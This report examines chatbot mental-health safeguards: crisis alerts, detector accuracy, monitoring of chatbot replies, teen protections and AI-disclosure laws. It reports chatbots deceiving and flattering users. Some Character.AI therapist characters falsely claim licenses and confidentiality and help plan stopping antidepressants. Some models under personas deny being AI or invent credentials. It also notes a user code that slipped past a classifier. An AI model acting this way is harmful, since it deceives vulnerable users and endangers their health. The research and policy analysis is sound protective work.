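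1. The user names one adult, such as a friend or relative, who has a week to accept the role.
2. If the automated system detects talk of self harm that suggests serious danger, ChatGPT warns the user that it may notify the contact. It also encourages the user to get in touch first and suggests ways to begin.
3. A small team of trained people reviews the situation. OpenAI aims to do this in under an hour.
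4. If the reviewers think the danger may be serious, the contact gets a brief message saying that self-harm came up and asking them to check in. It includes no text from the chat.

The main weakness of ChatGPT's crisis feature is that users have to set it up before they need it. Chatterjee (2026) reported in *NPR looked for ChatGPT's new crisis feature. It's hard to find* that the setup could be difficult for someone already in crisis. The feature also can't help people who have nobody to name, and many young people say they turned to AI for that reason.

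### Why most flags can be wrong

Even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms when the problem is rare. OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT users showed possible suicidal planning or intent in a given week. If the same share of a million users were at risk of suicide, a detector that caught 95% of them and wrongly flagged 1% of everyone else would flag 1,425 people who were at risk and 9,985 who were not.

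| | At risk | Not at risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,425 | 9,985 | 11,410 |
| Not flagged | 75 | 988,515 | 988,590 |
| All users | 1,500 | 998,500 | 1,000,000 |

The detector classifies 99% of users correctly, but only one in eight of the users it flags is at risk. It also misses 75 people who are at risk.

A second check can remove many false alarms. If human reviewers dismiss 95% of the wrong flags and keep 90% of the correct ones, about 1,280 correct flags and 500 wrong ones remain, so 72% of flags are now correct. But the reviewers also dismiss about 140 people who were at risk, which nearly triples the number missed.

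Reviewing flags also takes a lot of labor. With a billion weekly users, roughly ChatGPT's size in late 2026, this detector would produce 11.4 million flags a week. Reviewing them at five minutes each would take about 24,000 full-time workers. OpenAI has fewer flags to review for Trusted Contact because only some users enroll. Still, the Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* reports that a tiny group assigned to go through millions of messages cannot keep up, which is easy to believe given this calculation.

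The acceptable number of false alarms depends on what a flag triggers. An unnecessary helpline banner is a small annoyance, and Anthropic says it prefers showing one too often to missing someone who could use it. An unnecessary message to a parent might expose a teenager's private life or start a dangerous argument at home. A company can therefore reasonably show a banner at a low risk score but require a much higher score, or human review, before it alerts anyone.

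### Flagging the chatbot's behavior

Suicidal statements are at least visible in a single message, whereas dependence and delusions usually develop over many conversations and depend on facts about the user that the company doesn't know. Akpinar, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Risk, Not Harm*, a Microsoft paper from November 2026, therefore propose monitoring what the chatbot writes. They chose eight behaviors narrow enough to recognize in one reply:

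- claiming to be conscious
- claiming human experiences, such as a childhood
- claiming to have a body
- claiming emotions
- asking the user to stay or return for the chatbot's own sake
- presenting itself as better than human relationships
- promising to agree with the user whatever happens
- helping the user invade someone else's privacy

To train a detector, the researchers had an LLM write prompts designed to elicit each behavior and sent them to other models. LLM judges then labeled each of the 47,062 replies for all eight behaviors. One person checked 2,959 of the labels and agreed with 92.4%.

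They then compared several detectors. The simplest converts a reply into 3,072 numbers that represent its meaning and uses them to estimate the probability of each behavior. An LLM judge is slower and more expensive, but it can apply a written definition. In a cascade, the cheaper classifier runs first with a low threshold, and the judge examines only the replies that the classifier flags. In the table, precision is the share of flags that are correct, and recall is the share of real cases that the detector finds.

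| Detector | Precision | Recall | Share of checks that need the LLM judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple classifier | 76% | 74% | 0% |
| LLM judge | 80% | 78% | 100% |
| Cascade | 86% | 76% | 27% |

The cascade reduced calls to the judge more in ordinary conversations, where these behaviors are rare. On a sample from WildChat, a large public collection of chats with older GPT models, it needed 97.1% fewer calls. The paper reports that the cascade flagged 1.5% of replies in that sample and the judge alone flagged 0.4%, but these figures may have been switched, because the cascade flags a reply only if the judge also flags it.

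Role-play complicates detection. In Replika conversations posted on Reddit, the LLM judge flagged 26.7% of replies for claiming to have a body. Most of these contained stage directions between asterisks, such as a character hugging the user. Akpinar and colleagues had left role-play out of their training data and can't yet say whether the judge was right. The answer may depend on whether the user reads a hug as fiction or as evidence that somebody is there.

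The researchers also ran the cascade on the conversations in DelusionEval. After a reply that showed one of the behaviors, the next reply was about 3.6 to 7.3 times as likely as usual to show it again. Some of this increase could reflect differences between conversations, since a chatbot playing a girlfriend will express emotions throughout. Either way, a company learns more from a count over time than from a single flag.

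Akpinar and colleagues stress that a flag is not evidence that anyone has come to harm. They haven't tested whether users who receive many flagged replies end up worse off. The list also doesn't include confirming a delusion, so a chatbot could agree for weeks that a user's neighbors are spying on him without triggering a flag.

### Flagging patterns of overreliance

The second method from November 2026 assesses users' behavior. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines 14 behaviors that may indicate emotional overreliance, such as asking a companion chatbot to settle emotional questions or telling it that nobody else can meet one's needs. Annotators looked for these behaviors in 114 conversations that 110 adults donated from Character.AI and Replika, excluding pure role-play. They separately marked relational harm, meaning bad outcomes connected to the relationship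 with the chatbot.

At least one of the 14 behaviors appeared in 63.2% of the conversations but in only 9.8% of the users' messages. Relational harm appeared in 12 conversations (10.5%). Five conversations accounted for 61% of the messages showing any of the behaviors, so the heaviest users looked very different from the average user.

Several of the behaviors counted in the 63.2% are quite ordinary, such as telling the chatbot about one's private life, so the figure is not the share of people who were overreliant. One user counted as treating the chatbot as a genuine companion after asking about its "life as a spy," which could easily have been a game.

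The researchers tested three open-source LLMs as detectors, with various prompts. For 12 of the 14 behaviors, at least one version met their standard of .70 or higher on F1, a score that combines precision and recall. The detectors missed every case of the two rarest behaviors, compulsively returning to the chatbot and no longer needing to talk to others, which had appeared only once and five times. Both behaviors are close to the core of emotional dependence.

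The test was easier than real monitoring would be in two ways. The detectors could read up to five messages after the one they were judging, which a live system can't do. Also, one in five test messages showed the target behavior, far more than in actual conversations.

That second difference could greatly reduce precision. The best detector of emotional dependence on the chatbot scored .784. If its precision and recall were both 78%, it would have found 139 of the 178 relevant messages and wrongly flagged 39 of the 712 others, or 5.5%. At that rate, running it on all 12,726 user messages would produce nearly 690 false alarms, and only about one flag in six would be correct. The true proportion might be higher, because the researchers deliberately made half of the irrelevant test messages hard to distinguish from relevant ones. They warn that their scores don't predict precision in ordinary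 use.

Nguyen and colleagues argue that companies should respond to recurring and combined behaviors instead of isolated ones, and escalate gradually. This makes sense for dependence, because reacting to every sign would have interrupted nearly two-thirds of these conversations, often over something harmless. A product could wait until a user has deferred to the chatbot repeatedly and mentioned avoiding friends, then ask who else they talk to, and suggest a break only if the pattern continues.

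The evidence for that approach is still limited. With only 12 harmful conversations, the researchers couldn't establish how many repetitions should count as a pattern. "Dependency" was also one of the harms they marked, so some overlap between overreliance and harm was inevitable. Waiting for a pattern would also be a mistake when someone expresses suicidal intent, because one message may be the only warning.

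### Privacy and driving users away

To detect a crisis, a company has to process some of the most private things people write. Trusted Contact limits what the contact learns, but OpenAI's reviewers still have to assess the situation. Workers also read ChatGPT users' prompts, some of them sensitive and personal, to help improve the models, according to leaked documents reported in *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026). Users who confide in ChatGPT may not know that either group could read their chats.

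Akpinar and colleagues suggest scoring only the chatbot's replies. They would test detectors on synthetic or donated conversations, so that staff needn't routinely read users' chats, and would encrypt the results and delete them when no longer needed. They also advise against using the flags to judge individual users. This protects privacy but rules out alerts like those Trusted Contact sends, so a company that wants to intervene in emergencies needs a separate system with different rules.

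Some people will change what they write if they expect consequences, and a private code like the one an Ash user invented can get past a classifier. Others may leave the platform. Akpinar and colleagues warn that suppressing content outright can push users to less restrictive ones. The company's figures would then improve because they would no longer include the riskiest conversations, even if those users were now talking to a chatbot with no safeguards.

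### Training models to disagree and set boundaries

Detectors react after a conversation has become worrying. Developers also use training to make this less common, rewarding a model for disagreeing kindly, acknowledging that it is an AI and directing users to other people. Anthropic published results comparing its Claude 4.5 models, released in late 2025 and since followed by newer ones, with the earlier Opus 4.1.

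| Appropriate responses | Opus 4.1 | Opus 4.5 | Sonnet 4.5 | Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single messages showing clear risk of suicide or self-harm | 97.2% | 98.6% | 98.7% | 99.3% |
| Longer test conversations on the same topics | 56% | 86% | 78% | Not given |
| Real crisis conversations begun by an older model | 36% | 91% | 73% | Not given |
| Real conversations with possible sycophancy | Not given | 10% | 16.5% | 37% |

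The older model did almost as well as the newer ones on single messages but much worse in longer exchanges, so a company that tested only single messages would have seen little to fix.

The sycophancy results are harder to interpret because Anthropic didn't select those conversations for bad replies, and some may have contained little to correct. In simulated conversations, all three newer models scored 70% to 85% lower than Opus 4.1 for sycophancy and for encouraging delusions. Anthropic attributes Haiku's better recovery to training that emphasized pushback, which testers sometimes found excessive. It reduced the pushback in Opus 4.5 and thinks this explains that model's 10% result. Making a chatbot more enjoyable may therefore make it slower to correct users.

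Common Sense Media (2026) reported that Claude offered crisis resources and kept to its crisis response when testers pushed back or changed the subject. The group still advises teenagers not to use Claude for emotional support, arguing that a general-purpose assistant can't reliably judge when to inform, when to listen and when to refer someone elsewhere.

### Break reminders

A reminder to take a break is the gentlest limit on use. The idea came from OpenAI and MIT's study of heavy ChatGPT users. According to The New York Times, OpenAI's safety researchers weren't sure how hard to press the product team for it, and some employees thought the study was too small and lacked rigor. The company adopted the reminder only months later, after reports that some users had been badly affected. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* says that ChatGPT now reminds people to take breaks during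 very long sessions.

A user can dismiss a break reminder and continue typing. Someone who is manic at four in the morning may be the least likely to stop, and a student finishing an essay may find the message irritating. OpenAI mentions break reminders in its announcements of Trusted Contact and of its version for teenagers, but doesn't say in either how often people stop after seeing one. The company could find out by randomly varying when the reminder appears and comparing how long people continue and whether they return an hour later.

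### Limits for teenagers

OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025 and a separate version of ChatGPT for teenagers in August 2026. *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that the company automatically gives users this version if they state an age from 13 to 17 or if its software estimates that they are under 18. Parents who link their account to a teenager's can set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable and receive alerts in some high-risk situations, which now include eating disorders.

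The rules for the chatbot's behavior are also stricter. It should not use romantic language, encourage emotional dependence or imply that it has feelings. Axios' *OpenAI debuts ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) adds that the ban covers terms of endearment and that teenagers get more frequent break reminders.

The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* tested these promises directly in October 2026. The institute, part of Common Sense Media, had tested ChatGPT on teenage accounts in July and early August. After the launch, it repeated the prompts on the same kinds of accounts, using more than 4,000 prompts altogether. Its funders include some of the companies whose products it evaluates, though it says they have no control over its findings.

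Some of ChatGPT's protections worked, including its refusal of explicit sexual role-play, but others did not. After the launch, it missed more than a quarter of the crisis referrals that testers thought it should have made across the mental health conditions they tested. It still talked like a friend when testers treated it like a person, and some protections had become worse. The institute rated the product an "unacceptable risk" for anyone under 18.

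No parental alert arrived when testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent's. Alerts came only for accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations, so the institute suspects that they depend more on accumulated history than on what the teenager has just said. If so, OpenAI may be limiting false alarms by looking for a recurring pattern, which could miss a teenager who mentions suicide for the first time. Parents who think the alerts are working might also watch less closely than they would without them.

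Chakarian (2026), in *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents*, noted that OpenAI had also released its first report on teenagers' use. Future reports could give the number of alerts sent, how long each took and how many parents considered them justified. When eight states sued OpenAI that month, the company replied that ChatGPT has age-specific protections that many other AI products lack (Stanciuc, 2026, *‘OpenAI is hurting kids’*). That may be true, but the reply doesn't address the finding that some of these protections don't work.

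#### Guessing a user's age

None of these protections helps a teenager whom the software treats as an adult. OpenAI predicts a user's age from how long the account has existed, when the user is active, their usage patterns, the topics they discuss and the age they state. The Next Web's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Teens and will auto-enrol under-18s* reported that the company had not said how accurate these predictions were in testing.

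The Youth AI Safety Institute registered test accounts as adults and used them over many days. None switched to the teenage version, even after testers said they were 13 and the chatbot acknowledged it. Test accounts may not fully resemble a real teenager's, but an explicit statement of age is about the clearest clue a system could get. Making age detection more sensitive would also place more adults in the teenage version by mistake.

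Anthropic doesn't offer a version of its chatbot for minors. Users must confirm that they are at least 18, and classifiers flag conversations in which someone says they are younger. The company then reviews the account and disables it if the user is a minor. This means Anthropic doesn't have to design a chatbot that is safe for a 14-year-old, but a teenager in distress who mentions being 14 could lose access shortly afterward.

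#### Character.AI's ban on open-ended chat

Character.AI went further than OpenAI. In October 2025 it announced a ban on open-ended conversations between its characters and users under 18. It first capped these conversations at two hours a day, then lowered the cap until the ban took full effect on November 25. Teenagers could still use characters for activities such as making videos and interactive stories. The company also introduced new age checks.

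A ban is easier to enforce than a rule about tone because the software doesn't have to judge whether a reply is too affectionate. It still depends on identifying minors correctly. It also removes harmless or helpful conversations along with dangerous ones, and some teenagers will have moved to other companion apps. To judge whether the ban helped, researchers would need to know where those teenagers went and how they fared.

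### Evidence that safeguards help people

Most of the published evidence concerns what models write. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that after an update, 65% to 80% fewer replies fell short of the company's standards. OpenAI found that its 2026 safety updates improved safe responses by 50% in long test conversations about suicide and self-harm, and by 39% when the warning signs were spread across separate conversations. OpenAI designed these tests around hard cases and did not give the starting rates. The results are good evidence that the models changed, but they don't measure whether anyone became safer, because nobody in the tests was at risk.

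The same gap exists in research on young people. *Systemization of Knowledge (SoK): Human-Centered AI Safety for Youth* (Saha, Yu and Wang, 2026) reviewed 100 studies of children and AI. For most risks, researchers had proposed remedies but built few of them and evaluated even fewer. The evaluations often measured technical performance rather than protection from harm. Even the technical results could be poor. In one 2025 study cited in the review, the best moderation system missed about a third of risky conversations between young people and generative AI.

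Training a model to be less agreeable is the safeguard with the best evidence from human studies, which comes from Cheng and colleagues' experiments on advice about conflicts. In the month-long British trial, colder chatbots reduced attachment without improving health, so companies can't treat reduced attachment as evidence of better health when they evaluate a safeguard. Neither the experiments nor the trial tested whether such changes protect people in a crisis or a delusional spiral.

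For a helpline banner to prevent harm, the user has to notice it, contact the helpline, reach someone and benefit from the conversation. Anthropic cites studies in which crisis counseling reduced distress, but these support only the last step. A referral can fail at an earlier step. In one conversation that Nguyen and colleagues studied, a chatbot encouraged a woman to see a therapist, a response to which most safety tests would give the highest score. She replied that she was beginning to hate herself and couldn't afford a therapist.

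Withholding crisis resources from a random half of suicidal users would be unethical, but companies could randomly assign different wordings or timings of a crisis banner, or compare a plain helpline number with help making the call. With users' consent, researchers could ask a week later whether they had contacted anyone and how they were doing. Clinicians who ask patients about chatbot use could also record whether a safeguard had appeared and what the patient did next. Trusted Contact could be tested by inviting a random group of users to enroll and comparing everyone invited, including those who declined, with everyone who was not invited. Comparing only enrolled users with the rest would be misleading, because people who have a trusted friend to name are probably safer already.

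### The risk of abrupt limits

A limit that prevents new attachments may hurt people who are already attached. Earlier research described by Nguyen and colleagues found that some users of the companion app Soulmate reported grief, anxiety and trouble sleeping when it shut down. Replika's users reacted similarly when their companions became less affectionate in 2023. In the donated conversations, one woman who credited her chatbot with keeping her alive complained that it no longer sent her messages, flowers or poems, and asked it what had changed between them.

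This argument is about how to impose limits, and it doesn't justify leaving a harmful chatbot alone. The 19-year-old whose chatbot encouraged him to skip his medication grew less attached to it under a plan he had agreed to, with a support group to replace some of the companionship he lost. Most app users have neither an agreed plan nor a support group when a company changes a model overnight.

Character.AI gave teenagers about four weeks to adjust by shrinking their daily cap. That seems kinder than cutting them off in a day, but it also prolongs their contact with a chatbot the company has judged unsuitable for them. Nobody has compared the two approaches. A company could at least announce the date in advance, explain that the change is not a rejection and offer human support to its heaviest users. Character.AI may soon face the same problem with adults, because the bankrupt company plans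 to shut the platform down if it can't find a buyer.

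## Telling users that they are talking to a machine

A sentence saying that a chatbot is not a person is easy to add and doesn't require a company to detect a crisis. New York, California, Utah and the European Union all require some version of this disclosure. How much it can help depends on what the user has misunderstood.

Someone who opens a chat with a "therapist" might think a person is typing. She might know it is software but assume it is licensed to treat people. Or she might know it is unlicensed software and still take "I care about you" as a report of a feeling. The notice "You are talking to an AI" corrects only the first of these beliefs. She could read it and still not know that the software has no clinical license, or that a model can produce caring words without human feeling behind them.

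### Why knowing it is a machine doesn't prevent attachment

People in relationships with chatbots generally know they are talking to a machine. UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* summarizes the argument of researchers Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo, who cite several studies in which users knew this and still formed strong attachments.

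Telling users that they are talking to a machine may not stop them from responding to it socially, partly because people respond to social cues without first deciding whether the source deserves a social response. A question about how today went, following up on an earlier bad day at work, can feel considerate even to someone who could explain how the software produced it.

Knowing that a chatbot is a machine can also make it easier to confide in. Campos-Castillo argues that people open up to chatbots partly because a chatbot won't tease them or spread their secrets around school. Confiding tends to make people feel closer to the chatbot, and the chatbot can speed this up by seeming to confide first. *When AI Says "I have been in similar situations"* (2026) cites research in which a single personal disclosure by a chatbot drew deeper disclosures from users, although the chatbot had no experience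 to disclose.

The effect doesn't hold for everyone. Monteith and colleagues cite studies in which some people revealed more to a computer during health screening, but also counseling research in which some people put less effort into opening up to a chatbot.

Other users believe that a machine can care. *Large language models for promoting physical activity*, a review, found that participants often took a chatbot's conversational cues as evidence of real emotional or social capacities. Marketing can encourage this belief even when it discloses that the product is an AI. Replika's website, for example, has described it as "The AI companion who cares." The users in the harm logs who thought their chatbot was conscious already accepted that it wasn't human.

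### Identical replies under different labels

Researchers can isolate the effect of a label by showing people the same words and changing only the supposed author. *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* (Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment of this kind with German university students. Each participant spent about 15 minutes exchanging written answers with a partner, on personal topics such as their most treasured memory or on lighter ones. The researchers had prepared the partner's answers beforehand. Real students had written some, and Google's PaLM 2 model had written others while playing fictional students.

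Across two studies with 492 people, the researchers measured closeness with pictures of two overlapping circles, scored from 1 (least overlap) to 9 (most). Among the 334 people who discussed personal topics in the labeling study, those told that their partner was human finished at 4.17, compared with 3.72 for those told it was an AI, a difference of about a quarter of a standard deviation. People also wrote about 8% less when told their partner was an AI.

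Closeness still rose by 1.03 points in conversations labeled as AI, compared with 1.21 points in those labeled as human. Subtracting these gains from the final scores suggests that more than half of the final gap existed before the personal questions began. The label seems to have made people feel more distant at the start but did little to stop them from growing closer.

The experiment also shows why it would be risky not to tell users that they are talking to a machine. When everyone believed that the partner was human, the AI's answers to personal questions created more closeness than the real students' answers did (4.48 against 3.85), possibly because the AI's invented characters revealed more about themselves. However, the study excluded people with mental health problems and covered only one short exchange, so it can't show how a label affects a lonely person after a month.

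*Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports nine studies in which 6,282 people described an emotional situation and received a reply written by AI. People who thought a human had written the reply found it more empathic and supportive than people who thought an AI had, and they felt more positive and fewer negative emotions. The difference came mainly from replies that expressed shared feeling and care, so labelling a reply as AI-written can reduce the comfort people take from caring language. A review, *AI-Generated Empathy*, calls the wider pattern a paradox, because people rate AI's wording as more empathic than human wording but rate a text lower when they believe an AI wrote it.

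In January 2023 Rob Morris, co-founder of the mental health peer-support nonprofit Koko, announced that the service had used GPT-3 to help volunteers write to about 4,000 people. Recipients rated the assisted messages more highly, and response times halved, but Koko withdrew the feature. Morris wrote that it stopped working once people learned that a machine had helped write the messages, because simulated empathy "feels weird, empty."

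The Koko episode is weak evidence about disclosure because Morris announced the results on social media and Koko had not randomly assigned who learned about the AI. Critics also asked whether recipients had properly consented, and Morris replied that users had known about the feature and opted in.

### A label that tells people nothing new

All of these studies compare people who know about the AI with people who believe in a human author. Most users of Replika or ChatGPT don't hold that false belief, so a notice may change much less for them. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, tested this in July 2026, in the week before the EU's disclosure duty took effect. They had 1,500 British adults chat with a bot that argued for a government policy. The bot was the same for everyone, but the participants saw one of three things:

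| What participants saw | Average shift toward the bot's position (100-point scale) |
|---|---|
| No label | 12.6 |
| An "AI-generated" card before the chat and a banner during it | 13.1 |
| The same label, plus the bot's instructions to persuade them and conceal that goal | 6.3 |

The AI label made no meaningful difference to persuasion, to how warmly people felt toward the bot or to how manipulative they found it. Few people missed the label, as 97.8% recalled seeing it. A more likely explanation is that at least 98% of people in every group, including the one with no label, knew they were talking to an AI.

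Disclosing the bot's instructions did give people new information and halved the effect. A comparable notice on a companion app might tell users that the company tuned the chatbot to agree with them, or that it sends messages to bring them back. In the simulations by Chandra and colleagues, users who knew that a chatbot might be sycophantic fell into delusional spirals much less often. But nobody in the British experiment was seeking comfort, and Rauchfleisch and Jungherr warn that the disclosure may work less well once people get used to it.

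### What a chatbot answers when someone asks

A banner saying that a chatbot is an AI doesn't help a user who is on the phone, and the chatbot can contradict it. *Disclosure By Design* (Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues, 2026), a study led by the UK AI Security Institute, therefore proposes that a model should always admit to being an AI when someone sincerely asks. The model could still answer yes to "Are you my girlfriend?", because the study treats that as a question about a role, but it would always answer "Are you a human?" truthfully. This lets people role-play without frequent interruptions, but it can't protect someone who never thinks to ask.

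The study tested six text models with 20 versions of the question and 35 sets of instructions, repeating each combination ten times. With ordinary instructions, most models disclosed that they were AI nearly every time. A simple persona, such as a 20-year-old woman called Jane, cut the rate to below 50% in most of them. When instructed never to admit to being an AI, every model disclosed it less than 1.5% of the time. Adding an instruction to always disclose raised the rate, but it stayed below 25%.

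The models included GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, and newer ones may do better. Evasive answers also counted as failures, so the rates don't measure how often a model explicitly claimed to be human.

Professional roles have a similar effect. *AI Identity Disclosure Under Professional Personas* (Diep, 2025) tested 16 open-weight models with questions such as how they had acquired their knowledge. The models acknowledged being AI in more than 99% of answers under neutral instructions, but in 36.2% when playing a neurosurgeon, a financial adviser, a business owner or a musician. Some models playing the neurosurgeon described attending medical school.

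Diep didn't test a therapist persona, and the questions didn't directly ask whether the model was an AI. Telling the neurosurgeon persona to answer honestly about its "true nature" raised disclosure from 22.7% to 66.6%, while a general instruction to prioritize honesty raised it only to 26.2%.

### Chatbots that claim to be therapists

*No license required* (Hengesbach and Winters, 2026), a study done on behalf of two American consumer groups, looked for false professional claims by characters on Character.AI. It covered four of the most-used therapist characters and the most popular psychiatrist character, which together had about 18.6 million recorded interactions. One researcher played an adult with anxiety and depression who was unhappy with their medication, and exchanged roughly 100 to 200 messages with each character.

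One chatbot falsely said it was licensed. One character's profile called it "a licensed therapist," and the psychiatrist character's profile offered diagnosis and treatment. All five chatbots promised confidentiality, although Character.AI's policies let the company use and share what people write. One also claimed that it had struggled with medication itself.

Before a chat, Character.AI showed a notice that the character was "not a real person or licensed professional," but the notice disappeared once the conversation began. A line telling users to treat everything as fiction remained below the text box. The page also showed the three moving dots that usually mean a person is typing.

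The characters' false authority mattered because of the advice they gave. All of them flattered the user, and two that had first urged caution eventually supplied a plan for coming off an antidepressant. One of them wrote, "Forget the professional advice for a moment." A user who had forgotten the opening notice could reasonably have thought that one clinician was overruling another.

One tester held the five conversations and kept returning to the idea of stopping medication, so they can't show how often this happens. But a company's written rules may not stop it, since Character.AI already prohibited characters that give medical advice. Because users write the characters, the company has to find and remove false credentials in the characters' profiles and also stop the model from inventing new ones in conversation.

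### The dispute over repeated reminders

Some laws require a chatbot to keep repeating that it isn't human. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo argue that these reminders are unlikely to prevent attachment and may harm vulnerable users. Some users find comfort in a chatbot but are sad that it isn't a person, and a reminder could bring back that sadness when they feel most alone.

Their most serious concern is that a reminder might lead someone to think about leaving this reality to join the chatbot in its own. They note that a young person who died by suicide expressed this wish in a final message. The message shows that the wish can occur, but it isn't evidence that a reminder caused it.

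The case for reminders is also reasonable. The objection concerns people who knowingly seek out a chatbot, but others may be confused, such as a child, or an adult whose chatbot has just claimed to be human. A moment of sadness might also be worthwhile if it led someone to call a friend. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo accept that reminders can be useful in some contexts, and they want research on when to send them.

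The British experiment gives neither side much support. A permanent banner didn't reduce the bot's influence or make people feel colder toward it. But the conversations were about government policy, so they are weak evidence of how a banner would affect someone who talks to a chatbot late at night and has no one else to talk to.

No trial appears to have tested legally required reminders on people who are attached to an AI companion, though one would be fairly easy to run. A company could randomly assign consenting users to receive a notice only at the start, a notice every three hours, or one that appears after an emotional conversation has calmed down and suggests contacting someone. Researchers would measure distress soon after each notice, and loneliness and dependence a few months later.

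### What disclosure laws require

New York's AI companion law took effect on November 5, 2025, and California's followed on January 1, 2026. Davis Polk's *California and New York launch AI companion safety laws* notes that Maine, Texas and Utah already had AI disclosure laws, but that New York and California were the first states with special duties for companion chatbots. Both states' laws also require procedures for users who express suicidal thoughts.

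The table compares the disclosure duties. China's entry describes the draft rules on human-like AI that its internet regulator published in December 2025.

| Law | Who must be told | What the notice says | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York, companion chatbots | All users | They are not communicating with a human | At the start, though no more than once a day, and every three hours of continued use |
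| California, companion chatbots | Anyone who could reasonably be misled, and all known minors | The chatbot is AI and not human; minors also get a suggestion to take a break | Every three hours for minors; no repeat for adults |
| Utah, mental health chatbots | All users | The chatbot is AI and not human | Before first use, after seven days away, and whenever a user asks |
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | Everyone, unless it is obvious | They are interacting with an AI system | By the first interaction |
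| China, human-like AI (draft) | All users | The content comes from AI; after two hours, a suggestion to pause | At first use, at each new login, and when a user seems overly dependent |

An adult who talks to Replika all evening in New York should therefore get repeated notices, but in California they may get none because Replika openly calls itself an AI. Utah's law covers chatbots that offer mental health treatment or that people could reasonably expect to provide it, which excludes most general-purpose assistants. *State Chatbot Laws Are Moving From Transparency to Risk Management* also describes a broader Utah rule that requires prominent disclosure in some high-risk interactions, including those involving health services.

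The penalties also differ. New York's attorney general can seek up to $15,000 a day, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York and California Enact Landmark AI Companion Laws*. California lets people harmed by a violation sue the company. Utah's fines go up to $2,500 per violation. Article 50, which has applied since August 2, 2026, carries fines of up to €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

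Authorities can also act under older laws. *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules* (Mills, 2026) reports that Italy fined Replika's maker €5 million under data protection law, partly over its age checks.

By September 2026, twelve states had passed companion chatbot laws, according to Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026), in *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers*. The laws in New York, California and Hawaii were in force, and the article gives 2027 as the start date for the other nine. *State Chatbot Laws Are Moving From Transparency to Risk Management*, however, gives October 1, 2026 as the start date for Connecticut's law. Reminder schedules vary by state. Some states require a notice every three hours for adults and every hour for minors, according to a June 2026 map in MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws*.

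#### From notices to limits on behavior

The newest laws restrict what a chatbot may do. On September 10, 2026, California's governor signed Adam's Law, which expands the state's protections. Eichen and Leong (2026) explain in *Adam's Law* that companies must either determine every user's age or give everyone the protections meant for minors.

New York's governor signed a second law on October 28. It prohibits twelve kinds of "unsafe" feature for minors and for anyone whose age the company hasn't checked, with penalties of up to $25,000 per violation. Bot Mutiny's *New York Bans Unsafe AI Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026) notes that the law covers more than products marketed as companions. It exempts some narrow tools, such as a customer service bot that can't discuss anything else.

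*New York's AI chatbot law could change how adults use AI, too* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the law takes effect on January 1, 2027, and that its list includes simulated emotional relationships and "flattery or sycophancy." The article also notes that the law doesn't define where encouragement becomes flattery. For example, telling a nervous 15-year-old that her essay is good could be either one, depending on the quality of the essay.

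### Restrictions on AI therapy

Some states have gone further and restricted AI therapy itself. In August 2025 Illinois prohibited companies from offering therapy through AI unless a licensed professional provides it. Licensed therapists may use AI for administrative work and, with the client's consent, for some supporting tasks, but they can't let it communicate therapeutically with clients or make treatment decisions on its own. Each violation can bring a fine of up to $10,000.

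Other laws target false credentials. Since January 2026, California has barred AI products from using terms that imply a health care license. A Tennessee law that bars AI from posing as a licensed mental health professional took effect on July 1, 2026, according to Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026).

Illinois's act exempts self-help materials that don't claim to offer therapy, so whether it applies depends heavily on how a company describes its product. A general-purpose assistant that nobody has tested as a treatment can still talk to someone about depression every night, while a company with a carefully tested chatbot like Therabot would struggle to offer it to the same person as therapy.

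#### Wellness product or medical device

Federal rules also depend heavily on what a company says its product is for. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software as a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent a disease. Software that only encourages a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to disease is not a device. An app that claims to treat depression would normally need FDA review, but one that claims to help with everyday stress may not, even if both run on the same model.

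When an FDA advisory committee discussed generative AI for mental health in November 2025, the agency had not authorized any such device. Companies therefore have a strong reason to describe their products as wellness tools. A disclaimer that an app is "not a substitute for professional care" informs users, but it also supports the company's position that it isn't selling a treatment. If the conversation then proceeds like a therapy session, users may think they are receiving therapy despite the disclaimer.

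### How well the legal duties fit the evidence

The experiments support an opening notice wherever somebody could mistake a chatbot for a person. Kleinert and colleagues found that an AI can create closeness very effectively when people don't know it is an AI, and that labelling it reduces this a little. California and the EU require a notice for adults only where they might not already know they are talking to a machine, which fits the British results. New York's recurring notice for all users goes well beyond the evidence. Its timing is also odd, because someone who chats for two and a half hours every night will see only the opening notice, while someone in distress who chats until dawn will see several.

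China's draft rules would require chatbots to remind users that they are talking to a machine when they show signs of dependence. This targets the problem more directly, but software still can't detect dependence reliably. The reminder could also come at the moment that most worries Laestadius and Campos-Castillo.

Bans on false credentials address a documented problem, and they require companies to remove the false claim rather than just add a correction. Researchers still need to test whether people are less likely to follow dangerous advice from a chatbot that discloses that it has no license.

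The laws are weakest on simulated care. None of the notices in the table has to include a warning that a chatbot's affection is not evidence of feeling, or that a company may have tuned the chatbot to please users. New York's second law limits the behavior itself, but only for minors and users of unknown age. The month-long British trial suggests that such limits could reduce attachment, though not necessarily improve users' health.
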